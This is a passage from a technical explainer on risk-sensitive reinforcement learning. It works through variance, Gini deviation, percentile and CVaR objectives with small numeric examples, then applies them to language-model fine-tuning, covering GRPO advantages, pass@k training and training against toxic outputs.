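Since y is a single number, a program can try many starting values. Xia and Yu also show that there is only one peak when states and actions are continuous, without gaps, and rewards and transitions are linear in both. A standard portfolio problem meets this condition, and their algorithm reached its known solution from all five starting values tested.

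They also tested a stock-control problem that doesn't meet the condition, with ten periods and room for ten units. When the initial stock was 4 units or fewer, the algorithm always found the best policy. With more stock, it sometimes stopped at another policy of nearly the same value. Xia and Yu take this as a sign that local optima may be good enough in practice, but in the coin task the local optima are clearly worse than the best policy.

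Xia and Yu assume that the probabilities are known. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2018 method by Xie and colleagues that uses the same y while learning from episodes. Keeping y as a separate number removes the product of two averages from the gradient, so one episode is enough for each update. The squared return remains and still causes noise.

### Penalizing uneven steps instead

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to the variance of step rewards, which Bisi and colleagues had proposed as a measure of risk. The objective is the average step reward minus λ times the variance of the step rewards, and y is now a guess at the average step reward. For a fixed y, the agent maximizes the ordinary return of the modified reward

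r − λr² + 2λry.

Using step rewards instead of the return is attractive mainly because they depend on one step at a time, so the agent doesn't need to know its accumulated reward and any standard algorithm can learn from them.

The drawback is that the return variance and the step variance can be very different. Bisi and colleagues' upper bound on the return variance is the step variance divided by (1 − γ)². At a discount factor γ of 0.99, this bound is 10,000 times the step variance.

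Luo and colleagues show the opposite case with a maze in which each move gives a reward of −1 and reaching the goal gives a fixed reward. The shortest route crosses a square that gives a random reward of −15, −1 or 13, with an average of −1. A slightly longer route avoids the square, so its return has no variance. The variance of its per-step rewards is 10 when the goal reward is 10, and about 36 when the goal reward is 20, although the route is equally safe in both cases.

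The penalty can even make avoiding the goal score higher than reaching it. Suppose λ is 0.1 and the agent hasn't found the goal yet, so its average step reward, y, is −1. The modified reward for an ordinary move is −0.9. A goal reward of 20 becomes 20 − 40 − 4 = −24, and a goal reward of 40 becomes 40 − 160 − 8 = −128. Episodes last at most 100 moves, so without discounting, wandering until time runs out gives a total of −90. That is worse than reaching the goal when the goal reward is 20, but better when it is 40. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, Zhang and colleagues' method found the safe route with a goal reward of 20 and failed with 40.

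The method did better in Zhang and colleagues' own tests, on eight MuJoCo robot tasks with a little noise added to every action. Three earlier methods for return variance learned almost nothing, apart from one of them on one task. Zhang and colleagues combined their modified reward with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and compared the result with ordinary TD3. They scored each agent by the mean minus the variance of its return over 100 episodes, averaged over ten training runs. Their method scored higher on six of the eight tasks:

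| Task | Change in mean return | Change in return variance |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted double pendulum | +1% | −41% |
| Swimmer | −2% | −53% |
| Hopper | −3% | −71% |
| HalfCheetah | −44% | −98% |
| Ant | −53% | −96% |
| Walker2d | −55% | −88% |

On the first three tasks, the agent became much steadier with almost no loss of average return. On the other three, it lost about half its average return. This is a success by Zhang and colleagues' score, because the variance in these tasks is so large that the mean hardly affects the total, but it might not be one for someone who wants the robots to run fast.

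### Gini deviation

Luo and colleagues propose replacing variance, which is half the average squared difference between two independent returns, with *Gini deviation*, which uses the absolute difference instead. A return that is equally likely to be 0 or 10 has a variance of 25 and a Gini deviation of 2.5.

Doubling every reward doubles the mean and the Gini deviation of the return but quadruples its variance. If the objective is the mean minus λ times the Gini deviation, changing the unit of reward therefore doesn't change the best policy. If variance replaces the Gini deviation, the best policy can change unless the designer also adjusts λ.

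Gini deviation also gives less weight than variance to rare disasters. In the original parcel task, the policy with the highest average return has a Gini deviation of 3.1 and a variance of 54.4. If a collision led to a return of −109 instead of −13, the Gini deviation would rise to about 11.8, nearly four times as large, and the variance to about 1,268, or 23 times as large. This lower sensitivity makes training more stable, but it is a disadvantage for a designer mainly worried about collisions.

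The two measures are loosely related, since the standard deviation is always at least √3 times the Gini deviation. (Luo and colleagues print the variance in place of the standard deviation, but that version fails when returns are small. A coin flip between 0 and 0.1 has a Gini deviation of 0.025 and a variance of only 0.0025.)

The mean minus λ times the Gini deviation is a weighted average of all the percentiles of the return. The weight falls linearly from 1 + λ for the worst outcomes to 1 − λ for the best. If λ is at most 1, no weight is negative, so the agent can't gain by throwing reward away. With a larger λ it can, as it can when the penalty is variance. Gini deviation also fails the coin-flip test, so no reward can rank policies by it either.

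To reduce the Gini deviation, the agent runs a batch of episodes, sorts them by return, and gives the largest boost to those near the median. Luo and colleagues used batches of 10 to 50 episodes. They acknowledge that their method needs more data than methods that update the policy after every episode or step.

They compared it with several variance methods, using ten training runs for each. They chose tasks and rewards that would expose the weaknesses of variance, so the results don't measure how often those weaknesses matter in practice. In the maze, the double-sampling method did well when the goal was worth 20. When the goal was worth 40, that method and two other return-variance methods did worse, although the safe route was as safe as before.

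Luo and colleagues also modified the lunar lander task so that landing on the right added a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 90. The Gini method achieved about the same return as an ordinary policy gradient and landed on the left more often. None of the variance methods learned to land reliably, although one learned to land partway through training and then lost the ability.

The results were closer on three MuJoCo tasks where part of the track gave noisy rewards. The Gini method earned more than the methods for return variance and spent less time in the noisy area, but Zhang and colleagues' method also learned to avoid it. In two other tasks, the noise faded as the robot moved forward, so it had to cross the noisiest stretch to reach steadier rewards. Only the Gini method clearly learned to move forward.

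## Percentiles and the mean of the worst outcomes

Instead of reducing variance, someone concerned only about bad episodes would want to raise a low percentile of the return or the average return over the worst few percent of episodes. The usual workaround keeps the average return as the objective and subtracts a large penalty for each failure.

### A penalty is an exchange rate

Suppose a car earns 1 for completing a trip, −1,000 for a crash and 0 for staying parked. If a trip ends in a crash with probability p, driving earns (1 − p) − 1,000p on average, which is above 0 whenever p is below 1 in 1,001. One crash therefore cancels out the reward from 1,000 completed trips, but the penalty doesn't limit the crash rate, because the agent will accept a higher risk of crashing if completing a trip earns more.

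For example, suppose the designer wants a crash in at most 1% of episodes, and the car can drive carefully or fast.

| Action | Reward on arrival | Chance of a crash | Average, penalty 100 | Average, penalty 250 | Average, penalty 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay parked | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drive carefully | 1 | 0.5% | 0.50 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| Drive fast | 4 | 1.4% | 2.54 | 0.44 | −0.26 |

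No penalty makes the agent drive carefully. It drives fast with any penalty up to about 282 and stays parked with any larger one. A direct limit on crashes would allow careful driving. (It would also allow an agent to drive fast on five days out of seven and stay parked on the others, which keeps crashes at 1% and earns more on average.)

Published reward functions have often penalized crashes far too little relative to the progress they reward. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them in detail. For nine of the ten, they could compare a drive that crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the drive that crashed a higher return.

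Knox and colleagues then calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return under each of the nine reward functions. Even under the strictest, driving would score higher than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States. One of the nine was written for a racing game, where real-world standards don't apply, but the rest were meant for ordinary driving.

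A larger penalty for crashing would fix this fault, but it can also stop an agent from learning, because early in training the agent crashes so often that its best choice is not to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent's driving improves.

### Searching over targets

A designer can maximize a low percentile of the return by considering one target return at a time. For a fixed target, the probability of falling short is an expected utility, so dynamic programming can minimize it if the state includes the accumulated reward. The designer then searches for the highest target that the agent can reach with the required probability.

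Here are the results for the parcel robot when the goods lift is out of service.

| Target return | Lowest possible chance of falling short | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | Courtyard, then slow |
| 7 | 10% | Corridor, then slow if clear and fast if crowded |
| 9 | 12.5% | Courtyard, then fast |
| 11 | 20% | Corridor, then always fast |

The highest target the robot can miss in fewer than 15% of episodes is 9, so 9 is the best possible 15th percentile. The best possible 5th percentile is 5, and the best possible 25th percentile is 11. Each of these values requires a different policy.

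A higher target is never easier to reach, so the search can halve the range of possible targets in every round. Ten rounds narrow the range by a factor of about 1,000, but each round requires solving a complete planning problem.

A percentile doesn't depend on how low the returns below it are, so the robot maximizes its 25th-percentile return by speeding through crowds and colliding in a fifth of episodes.

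### A formula for the mean of the worst outcomes

CVaR does count the size of those losses. R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published a formula in 2000 that turns it into a search over a single number y:

CVaR_α(G) = the largest, over y, of { y − (1/α) E[max(y − G, 0)] }

The term max(y − G, 0) is the shortfall, the amount by which the return G falls below y. The ten sample returns from the parcel task are −13, 3, 3 and seven 11s, and α is 20% in this example.

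| y | Average shortfall | y minus average shortfall / 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| −13 | 0 | −13 |
| 0 | 1.3 | −6.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 | −5 |
| 7 | 2.8 | −7 |
| 11 | 4.0 | −9 |

The largest value is −5, the average of the worst two returns. Raising y by 1 adds 1 to the expression and subtracts the share of episodes with returns below y, divided by α. The expression stops growing once that share reaches α, so the best y is the VaR.

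Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott used the formula in 2011 to optimize CVaR by dynamic programming. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes the construction. For a fixed y, the agent only has to minimize the average shortfall below y, which is again an expected utility. The state includes the accumulated reward k, and the agent receives no reward until the last step, when it gets −max(y − k, 0). An outer search then tries different values of y. This works because the formula maximizes over y and planning maximizes over policies, and the two maximizations can be done in either order.

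For the parcel task at the 50% level, again without the lift, three of these values give:

| y | Policy with the smallest average shortfall | Average shortfall | y minus average shortfall / 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Courtyard, then slow | 0 | 5 |
| 7 | Corridor, then always slow | 0.8 | 5.4 |
| 11 | Corridor, then fast if clear and slow if crowded | 4 | 3 |

The best policy takes the corridor and always drives slowly, which gives a CVaR of 5.4. As with variance, the right y depends on the policy, so we can't use a single y to rank all policies.

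The outer search has to cover the whole range of y. Suppose a program alternated between finding the best policy for the current y and resetting y to that policy's VaR, as the algorithm for mean and variance did with the mean. Starting from y = 5, it would choose the courtyard, whose return is always 5, so y would stay at 5 and the program would stop.

Ávila Pires and colleagues replace the outer search with a grid. They state that the loss in CVaR is at most 4ε if the grid spacing and the error in the average shortfall are both at most ε. That bound seems to lack a factor of 1/α. At the 5% level, a policy that loses 20ε in one episode out of 20 and is otherwise perfect has an average shortfall at most ε too high, but its CVaR is 20ε too low. At low levels, the inner problem must therefore be solved much more accurately than the bound suggests. They also leave open how wide the grid should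 be in practice.

### A plan that the agent would reject halfway

Suppose a random transition takes an agent left or right with equal probability. On the right, it receives a reward of 200. On the left, it chooses between a certain reward of 0 and a gamble that gives −100 or 400 with equal probability. The aim is to maximize the mean return over the worst half of episodes. The numbers come from *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025), which includes one more action on the left.

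| Plan for the left branch | Returns seen from the start | Mean of the worst half, from the start | Mean of the worst half, once on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the sure 0 | 0 or 200, at even odds | 0 | 0 |
| Take the gamble | −100 (25%), 200 (50%) or 400 (25%) | 50 | −100 |

At the start, the gamble is the better plan. It loses in only a quarter of all episodes, so the rest of the worst half consists of 200s from the right branch. Once the agent is on the left, those 200s are no longer possible. The worst half of the gamble's outcomes is then all −100, so an agent that reapplied the same objective would take the sure 0.

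CVaR is therefore time-inconsistent, like the mean-variance objective. If the designer cares about the spread of returns over many episodes, the agent should keep to its original plan. An agent that switched plans on the left would average 0 instead of 50 over the worst half of its episodes. But a person who faces the choice once, and is already on the left, has little reason to care about the 200 they could have had.

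With Bäuerle and Ott's method, the agent keeps to the plan because y is fixed at the start, here at its best value of 200. On the left, the gamble has an average shortfall of 150 and the sure 0 has a shortfall of 200, so the agent still gambles. Recalculating CVaR at every step would make the agent consistent in another way, but the agent would no longer optimize the CVaR of the whole return.

### Tracking a risk level instead

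The accumulated reward is awkward to add to the state because it can take any value and its range varies between tasks. Many researchers preferred to track a *risk level*, the fraction of still-possible episodes that count towards the worst outcomes. A risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid of levels would suit any task. The approach also seemed to give the best policy for every starting level in a single calculation.

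The idea is to divide the worst episodes among the branches. In the tree above, each branch contains half of all episodes. If a share ζ of the worst half comes from the left, it must consist of the worst ζ of the left-hand episodes, and the remaining 1 − ζ comes from the right. The CVaR at the 50% level is the lowest value, over all ζ from 0 to 1, of

ζ × (left-hand CVaR at level ζ) + (1 − ζ) × (right-hand CVaR at level 1 − ζ).

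This works for any policy that ignores the risk level. In 2015, Yinlam Chow, Aviv Tamar, Shie Mannor and Marco Pavone claimed that it also works for planning, with the program choosing the best action separately at each level. Their claim amounts to swapping a maximum and a minimum:

max over policies, min over ζ = min over ζ, max over actions

The left side of the equation is the correct CVaR problem, in which the agent picks a policy that is then evaluated under the division that makes it look worst. On the right side, the action may depend on ζ, an advantage the agent doesn't have in reality. The right side can be larger than the left but never smaller.

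Other researchers built on the claim for years, including in a method for planning the motion of automated vehicles. Hau, Delage and colleagues refuted it in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) with a one-step task. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In one state it always gets a reward of 10. In the other it chooses between a certain 0 and a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. The risk level is again 50%, and ζ is the share of the worst half of outcomes that comes from the state with the choice.

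| ζ | Value with the gamble | Value with the sure 0 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

The true CVaR of each action is the lowest number in its column, −14 for the gamble and 0 for the sure 0, so the best possible CVaR is 0. The swapped calculation takes the lowest number in the last column and gives 4, which no policy achieves. A finer grid of risk levels doesn't help, because the table already contains the exact minimum of each column.

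Hau and colleagues suspect that the mistake went unnoticed because the formula is correct for evaluating a fixed policy. They also found that a method for a related measure, entropic value at risk, is wrong even for evaluating a fixed policy.

The error can also lead to the wrong action. To show this, Hau and colleagues take the earlier tree with the 200 on the right and add a third action on the left that is best only for an agent with little concern for risk. At the 50% level, the method picks an action whose CVaR it computes as 100. The true CVaR is 0, while the gamble on −100 or 400 would have given 50. Changing the rewards can make this loss arbitrarily large.

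Godbout and Durand trace the failure to two conditions on the risk level that can't both hold. The policy from the faulty method takes the sure 0 on the left if the risk level there is at most 50%, and the third action otherwise. The program calculates that the level stays at 50%, so the agent takes the 0. But then the worst half of all episodes consists entirely of zeros from the left, so every left-hand episode belongs to it and the level there should have been 100%. At 100%, the policy would have taken the third action. The stored value of 100 comes from a mixture of zeros and 200s that is not the real worst half of episodes.

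They prove that such errors never make the stored value lower than the true CVaR. The errors can therefore make a policy look safer than it is, which is dangerous for an agent meant to be cautious. The stored value is exact for policies that ignore the risk level, and for some that use it. For example, in the same tree, a policy that takes the gamble at levels of 50% and above, and the sure 0 below, has a stored value and a true CVaR of 50.

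Godbout and Durand also show that no single policy is best for every starting level. In this tree, the best plans for starting levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the left branch with a risk level of 50%. There, they require the sure 0, the gamble and the third action respectively, but a policy that sees only the state and the risk level can choose just one. The method therefore loses much of its appeal, and Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each starting level, as Bäuerle and Ott's method already does. Godbout and Durand still see a practical advantage in using a variable that stays between 0 and 1, and leave open whether a corrected method could always find the best policy for one chosen level.

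### Why percentiles escape the problem

Planning for a percentile can safely use a risk level. Here the level is the share of episodes allowed to fall below a target, and the planner can divide that share among the branches in the most favourable way.

If the aim is a high 30th percentile in the tree with the 200 on the right, the program can assign the whole allowance to the left branch. That branch contains half of all episodes, so 60% of the episodes there may fall short. The gamble falls short of 200 in only half of them, so an agent that takes it still returns at least 200 in 75% of all episodes. This makes the 30th percentile 200, instead of the 0 it would be if the agent took the sure 0.

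Hau and colleagues prove that the VaR equals the largest value, over all ways of dividing the allowance, of the lowest VaR among the branches. Planning adds a maximum over policies, and the two maxima can be taken in either order. The program must also swap the maximum over actions with the minimum over branches, which doesn't change the result because each branch's action can be chosen without affecting the others. The method fails for CVaR because its formula takes the least favourable division, and swapping that minimum with the maximum over policies can change the result.

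The program has to store a value for every state and every risk level, which amounts to a whole percentile curve for each state. This is consistent with the finding that no finite set of statistics that includes a percentile is Bellman closed.

A similar 2022 method by Li, Zhong and Brandeau needed a small correction. When a fair coin pays 0 or 1, any number from 0 to 1 is a valid median. They had defined their objective as the lower end of such ranges, but their equations gave the upper end.

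### Learning from the worst episodes

When the probabilities are unknown, the most common approach is a policy gradient for CVaR. The agent runs a batch of episodes, finds the return q at the chosen percentile, and uses only the episodes with returns at or below q. It multiplies each of these episodes' gradient terms by G − q, where G is the episode's return. At the 5% level, 50 episodes out of 1,000 contribute to the update, and the other 950 only help to locate q.

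The factor G − q is never positive, so each update makes the actions in bad episodes less likely and never directly reinforces those in good episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem "blindness to success" and demonstrates it with a maze. Reaching the target earns 16 points, and each step subtracts 1, up to 32 steps. The short route crosses a zone where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and imposes a random penalty averaging 32 points.

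The guard lowers the short route's return by only 6.4 points on average, so that route has the higher average return. But in the worst 5% of crossings, the guard's penalty averages about 76 points, more than twice what the agent loses by walking for all 32 steps, so the long route is better for CVaR. The standard method never learned the long route because it used only the worst 5% of each batch. Those episodes were almost always ones in which the agent met the guard or failed to reach the target, and they never included a successful trip by the long route.

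Learning can stop completely if many bad episodes have the same return. At one point, about 90% of episodes in the maze reached neither the target nor the guard, and all had the same low return. Then G equals q for every episode in the tail, so the update is zero. Greenberg and colleagues prove a bound on the chance of escaping. If a share β of episodes ties for the lowest return, β is larger than the risk level α, and each batch has N episodes, the chance of escaping within n updates is at most

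n × e^(−2N(β − α)²).

If the risk level is 5%, a quarter of episodes are tied and each batch has 400 episodes, the chance is below one in 10 million even after a million updates.

To address this, they began training with the ordinary average and gradually lowered the risk level, so the agent could learn from successes before it became cautious. A separate program learned which conditions produced bad episodes and chose them more often, with weights to correct for the extra sampling. In the maze, for example, it could raise the chance of a guard. The combination learned faster than the standard method in the maze, a driving task and a server-allocation task, and reached a higher CVaR and mean. The method requires some control over the training conditions, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible elsewhere.

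Later methods try to learn from all the episodes without that control. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable one, on the grounds that an agent often needs to be cautious only in certain places. Luo and Delage note that this works mainly when the cautious and ordinary policies would act alike in most states. They also describe a 2024 method by Kim and Min that multiplies the reward at each step by the predicted chance that the episode will end in the bad tail.

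*Return Capping*, the 2025 paper quoted earlier, uses the shortfall formula. Minimizing the average shortfall below y is the same as maximizing the average of min(G, y), the return capped at y. At each step, the agent can receive the change in the capped running total as its reward. Suppose the cap is 7 and the original rewards are 5, 4 and −6. The running totals are 5, 9 and 3, and the capped totals are 5, 7 and 3, so the new rewards are 5, 2 and −4. Every episode now contributes to training, and the agent gets feedback before the episode ends.

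The right cap is the VaR of the best policy, which the agent doesn't know at first. If it used the VaR of its current policy instead, it could again fail to learn from successful episodes. In the maze, the cap would equal the return of a failed episode, so reaching the target would earn no extra reward.

Luo and Delage use percentiles to help the agent learn CVaR. CVaR at the 5% level equals the average of the percentiles (VaRs) at all levels from 0 to 5%, so they can replace CVaR with a weighted sum of the two without changing the objective. The agent can then learn the percentile part from every step of every episode.

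To do this, it adapts a Q-learning method that Hau and colleagues published in 2025. In its simplest form, the agent keeps an estimate of the return for each state and percentile level. After each step, it adds the reward to a randomly chosen percentile of the next state's return and uses the sum as a sample of the current state's return. At the 5% level, it raises the estimate by 0.05 units if the sample is higher and lowers it by 0.95 units if the sample is lower, so good episodes change the estimate as well as bad ones. These changes balance when 5% of samples are lower, so the estimate settles at the 5th percentile.

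Luo and Delage report that their method needs far fewer episodes than the standard CVaR gradient and consistently did better than the other methods they tested. They chose tasks in which an observer can check whether the agent is avoiding a known risk. For simplicity, their policies use only the current state, although the best policy for CVaR generally needs the accumulated reward too. The method may therefore learn quickly but reach a lower CVaR than an agent whose state includes the accumulated reward could.

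## Language models scored on whole answers

Training a language model to answer questions fits the standard reinforcement learning problem, with one answer as the episode. Each action adds a *token* (a word or part of a word), and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) uses this setup, with a reward of zero at every token except the last. Since the state contains the whole history, any score of an answer can serve as a Markov reward at the last token. Credit assignment is still a problem because the score arrives after hundreds or thousands of actions.

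For mathematics and code, a program usually checks the final answer or runs tests, then gives a right answer 1 and a wrong one 0. For tone or safety, the score usually comes from a reward model trained on human judgments. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that the chance of sampling a correct solution falls exponentially with the length of the reasoning. For example, if each of 50 steps is right 95% of the time, about 8% of answers contain no mistake.

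### Comparing answers to the same prompt

In *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO), a widely used method, the model writes several answers to one prompt and the training program compares their scores. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, describe how it calculates the credit for an answer, called its *advantage*:

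advantage = (score − average score of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's score. A solution that goes wrong only in its last line therefore loses credit for every earlier line, and a right answer reached by a faulty argument gains credit for the faulty steps.

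If all the answers in a group score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. With groups of eight, a model that solves a prompt 5% of the time gets every answer wrong in 66% of groups.

GRPO subtracts the group average as a baseline, which mostly reduces noise, but dividing by the standard deviation changes the objective. If the model solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)), so the average update is ∇p / √(p(1 − p)). This is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximizes the average of that function over prompts instead of the average success rate. *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (2025) leaves out the division because it biases the update.

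### Credit for single steps

Sharing one number among all tokens is especially wasteful when a model works as an agent, calling tools over many turns. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) lists 56 core methods that assign credit more finely. Some assign it to single tokens or to segments such as one reasoning step, and others to whole turns or to individual models working together.

Two methods from September 2026 measure which steps should get special treatment. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures how improbable each response was under the model that wrote it. The method averages −log(probability) over the response's tokens, then divides the result by the average for the episode. If an episode has three responses with values of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8, their scores are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. The training program uses these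 scores to decide how to mix two group comparisons at each step. Computing the scores takes almost no extra computation, because the program has already recorded the probabilities. But an improbable response isn't always important, since unusual wording can raise the score without affecting the result.

*Critical-State RL* (2026) measures how much the outcome varies with the choice made at one tool call. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time whatever it does at the first call, but 20% or 80% of the time depending on what it does at the second. Training should then focus on the second call. Comparing alternatives from that point removes the noise caused by other differences between whole episodes. The measurement has to be repeated for each new task and model, and training one call can change the others because they share parameters. The main study tests whether the method picks the right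 call to train, not whether the measured variances are accurate.

### Several attempts at one prompt

When a program can check answers, a user can ask for several and keep one that passes. The usual measure of success is then *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k independent answers is right. For a prompt that the model solves with probability p, pass@k equals 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Model | Success on prompt 1 | Success on prompt 2 | Average success | pass@4 |
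|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even model | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Specialist | 100% | 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

As with variance, the coin-flip argument shows that no score for a single answer can rank models by pass@4. The even model behaves as if it flipped a coin before each answer to choose between this specialist and one that solves only prompt 2, but its pass@4 is higher than either specialist's. A reward that scores k answers together is enough, because pass@k is defined on exactly k independent answers.

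The slope of pass@k for one prompt is

∇[1 − (1 − p)ᵏ] = k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p.

Under pass@k, an answer changes the result only if the other k − 1 all fail, which happens with probability (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, where p is the chance that a single answer is correct. Any of the k answers could be the deciding one, so the prompt's weight is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* that this weight is never negative. On any single prompt, pass@k and average success therefore push the model in the same direction, and they differ only in how much each prompt counts.

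The same calculation works for any objective that averages a function f(p) over prompts, because each prompt's weight is then the slope f′(p).

| Objective, when answers are right or wrong | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 50% | Weight at p = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average success | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| pass@4 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.004 |
| GRPO, with very large groups | 10.1 | 2 | 3.3 |
| Risk-seeking exponential utility, λ = 2 | 3.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
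| Mean of the worst 20% of answers to each prompt | 0 | 0 | 5 |

*Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models* uses the objective in the exponential row, which, like pass@k, gives hard prompts more weight. The objective in the last row gives hard prompts less weight, because the worst fifth of the model's answers to a prompt are all wrong until it solves that prompt more than 80% of the time, and a small improvement on a hard prompt leaves them all wrong.

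### How the other answers change the reward

In *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, Walder and Karkhanis (2025) turn pass@k into a reward for each answer. When the model writes n answers to a prompt, each correct answer gets k/n. Each wrong answer gets k/n times the probability that k − 1 answers drawn at random from the other n − 1 include a correct one. They prove that the average update then equals the gradient of pass@k. In their experiments, they used a less noisy version, which rewards each answer by how much it raises the best score in a set of k. Here are both versions for four answers and k = 2.

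| Right answers among the four | Reward for a right answer | Reward for a wrong answer | Less noisy version, right answer | Less noisy version, wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| 4 | 1/2 | – | 0 | – |

In the first version, if three of the four answers are right, the wrong one gets the same reward as the others, because every pair that includes it also includes a right answer. In the second, the same right answer gets a reward of 1/2 if it is the only right one and 0 if all four are right. Neither version helps when all four are wrong.

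Chen and colleagues derive similar rewards and add GRPO's division by the standard deviation. They note that ordinary training makes its largest updates on prompts the model solves half the time, while pass@k training makes them on harder ones. (They put the peak at a success rate of 25% for k = 8. With 32 answers per prompt, their formulas give 25% for k = 4 and 12.5% for k = 8.)

### Gains with several tries, losses with one

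Both groups compared pass@k training with ordinary training. Each pair of numbers in the table gives the percentage of prompts solved with one try, then the percentage solved with several.

| Model and task | Ordinary training | pass@k training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2 9B, mathematics | 22.2 / 42.6 | 20.7 / 48.4 |
| Gemma2 9B, coding | 37.7 / 61.0 | 35.8 / 71.9 |
| Llama3.1 8B, coding | 67.4 / 72.8 | 63.6 / 79.3 |
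| Gemma2 9B, easy ARC-AGI-1 puzzles | 2.0 / 8.2 | 26.7 / 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Enigmata puzzles | 12.9 / 21.3 | 17.9 / 29.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, Enigmata puzzles | 45.2 / 56.0 | 44.5 / 57.4 |
| Seed1.5-VL-Small, two tests with pictures | 63.7 / 78.9 | 63.0 / 80.0 |

The first four rows come from Walder and Karkhanis, who trained for pass@8, tested with 16 tries and averaged three runs. The other rows come from Chen and colleagues.

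Success with several tries rose in every row. Success with one try rose only in the two rows where ordinary training had left the model at 13% or less, and fell slightly in the rest. This suggests that when ordinary training stalls because right answers are rare, pass@k training gets learning started, which improves both success rates. Otherwise, pass@k training seems to trade some success on the first try for more success over several.

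The Enigmata results fit this. On that test's cryptography puzzles, the 7B model solved 1.2% with one try after ordinary training and 14.0% after pass@k training. A second stage of ordinary training then raised its score to 96.9%. The 32B model reached 95.8% with ordinary training alone, so it did not need the pass@k stage.

Switching objectives partway through training can recover lost first-try accuracy. Walder and Karkhanis trained for pass@8 for 1,500 steps and then for average success, and the model did better with several tries without doing worse with one. Chen and colleagues got their best overall results the same way, with one-try accuracy of 30.8% for the 7B model and 46.8% for the 32B model. The second stage may have increased the total amount of training, which could explain part of their improvement.

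Barakat and colleagues explain why average success can fall as pass@k rises, even though a higher success rate on any one prompt improves both. The model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that helps with one can hurt another. Suppose an update raises success on a hard prompt from 10% to 11% and lowers it on an easy one from 90% to 88%. Average success falls by half a percentage point, but pass@8 rises by 3.7 points on the hard prompt and hardly changes on the easy one, where eight attempts almost never all fail.

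Training a 1.5B Qwen mathematics model for pass@8 in five separate runs raised pass@8 from 83.8% to 85.5% after 500 steps, but lowered success with one try from 70.1% to 67.7%. Judging by the angle between them, the updates for the two objectives were almost unrelated at the start and pointed in partly opposite directions from the first checkpoint onwards. Success with one try falls only when some hard prompts call for updates that conflict with those for the other prompts.

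### Training against the worst answers

Pass@k depends on the best of several answers, but the worst answers matter more when the concern is rare toxic or dangerous output. Chaudhary and colleagues were early to train language models on CVaR. To avoid blindness to success, they followed Greenberg and colleagues in starting with full batches and gradually narrowing the updates to the lowest-scoring answers.

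GPT-2, a small model from 2019, was trained to continue film reviews in a positive tone. On the most negative prompts, the sentiment score was −2.61 for the original model, −1.16 after ordinary training on human preferences and −0.44 after tail training. Results on two toxicity tests also improved. Tail training also beat ordinary training on average over all prompts, perhaps because the easy prompts had little room for improvement. However, the model became less fluent. It was slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews, with a perplexity of 47.4 against 44.3 (lower is better), and the more cautious settings tested made this worse.

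Each batch contained one answer per prompt, so the lowest scores came largely from the most hostile prompts, which is different from taking the worst answers to each prompt. Suppose the even model and the specialist score 1 for a harmless answer and 0 for a toxic one, with the same probabilities as before. If we pool the prompts, the worst half of answers averages 0 for both models. If we take the worst half for each prompt and then average, the even model still scores 0, but the specialist scores 0.5. The specialist is better by this second measure, although it was worse by pass@4.

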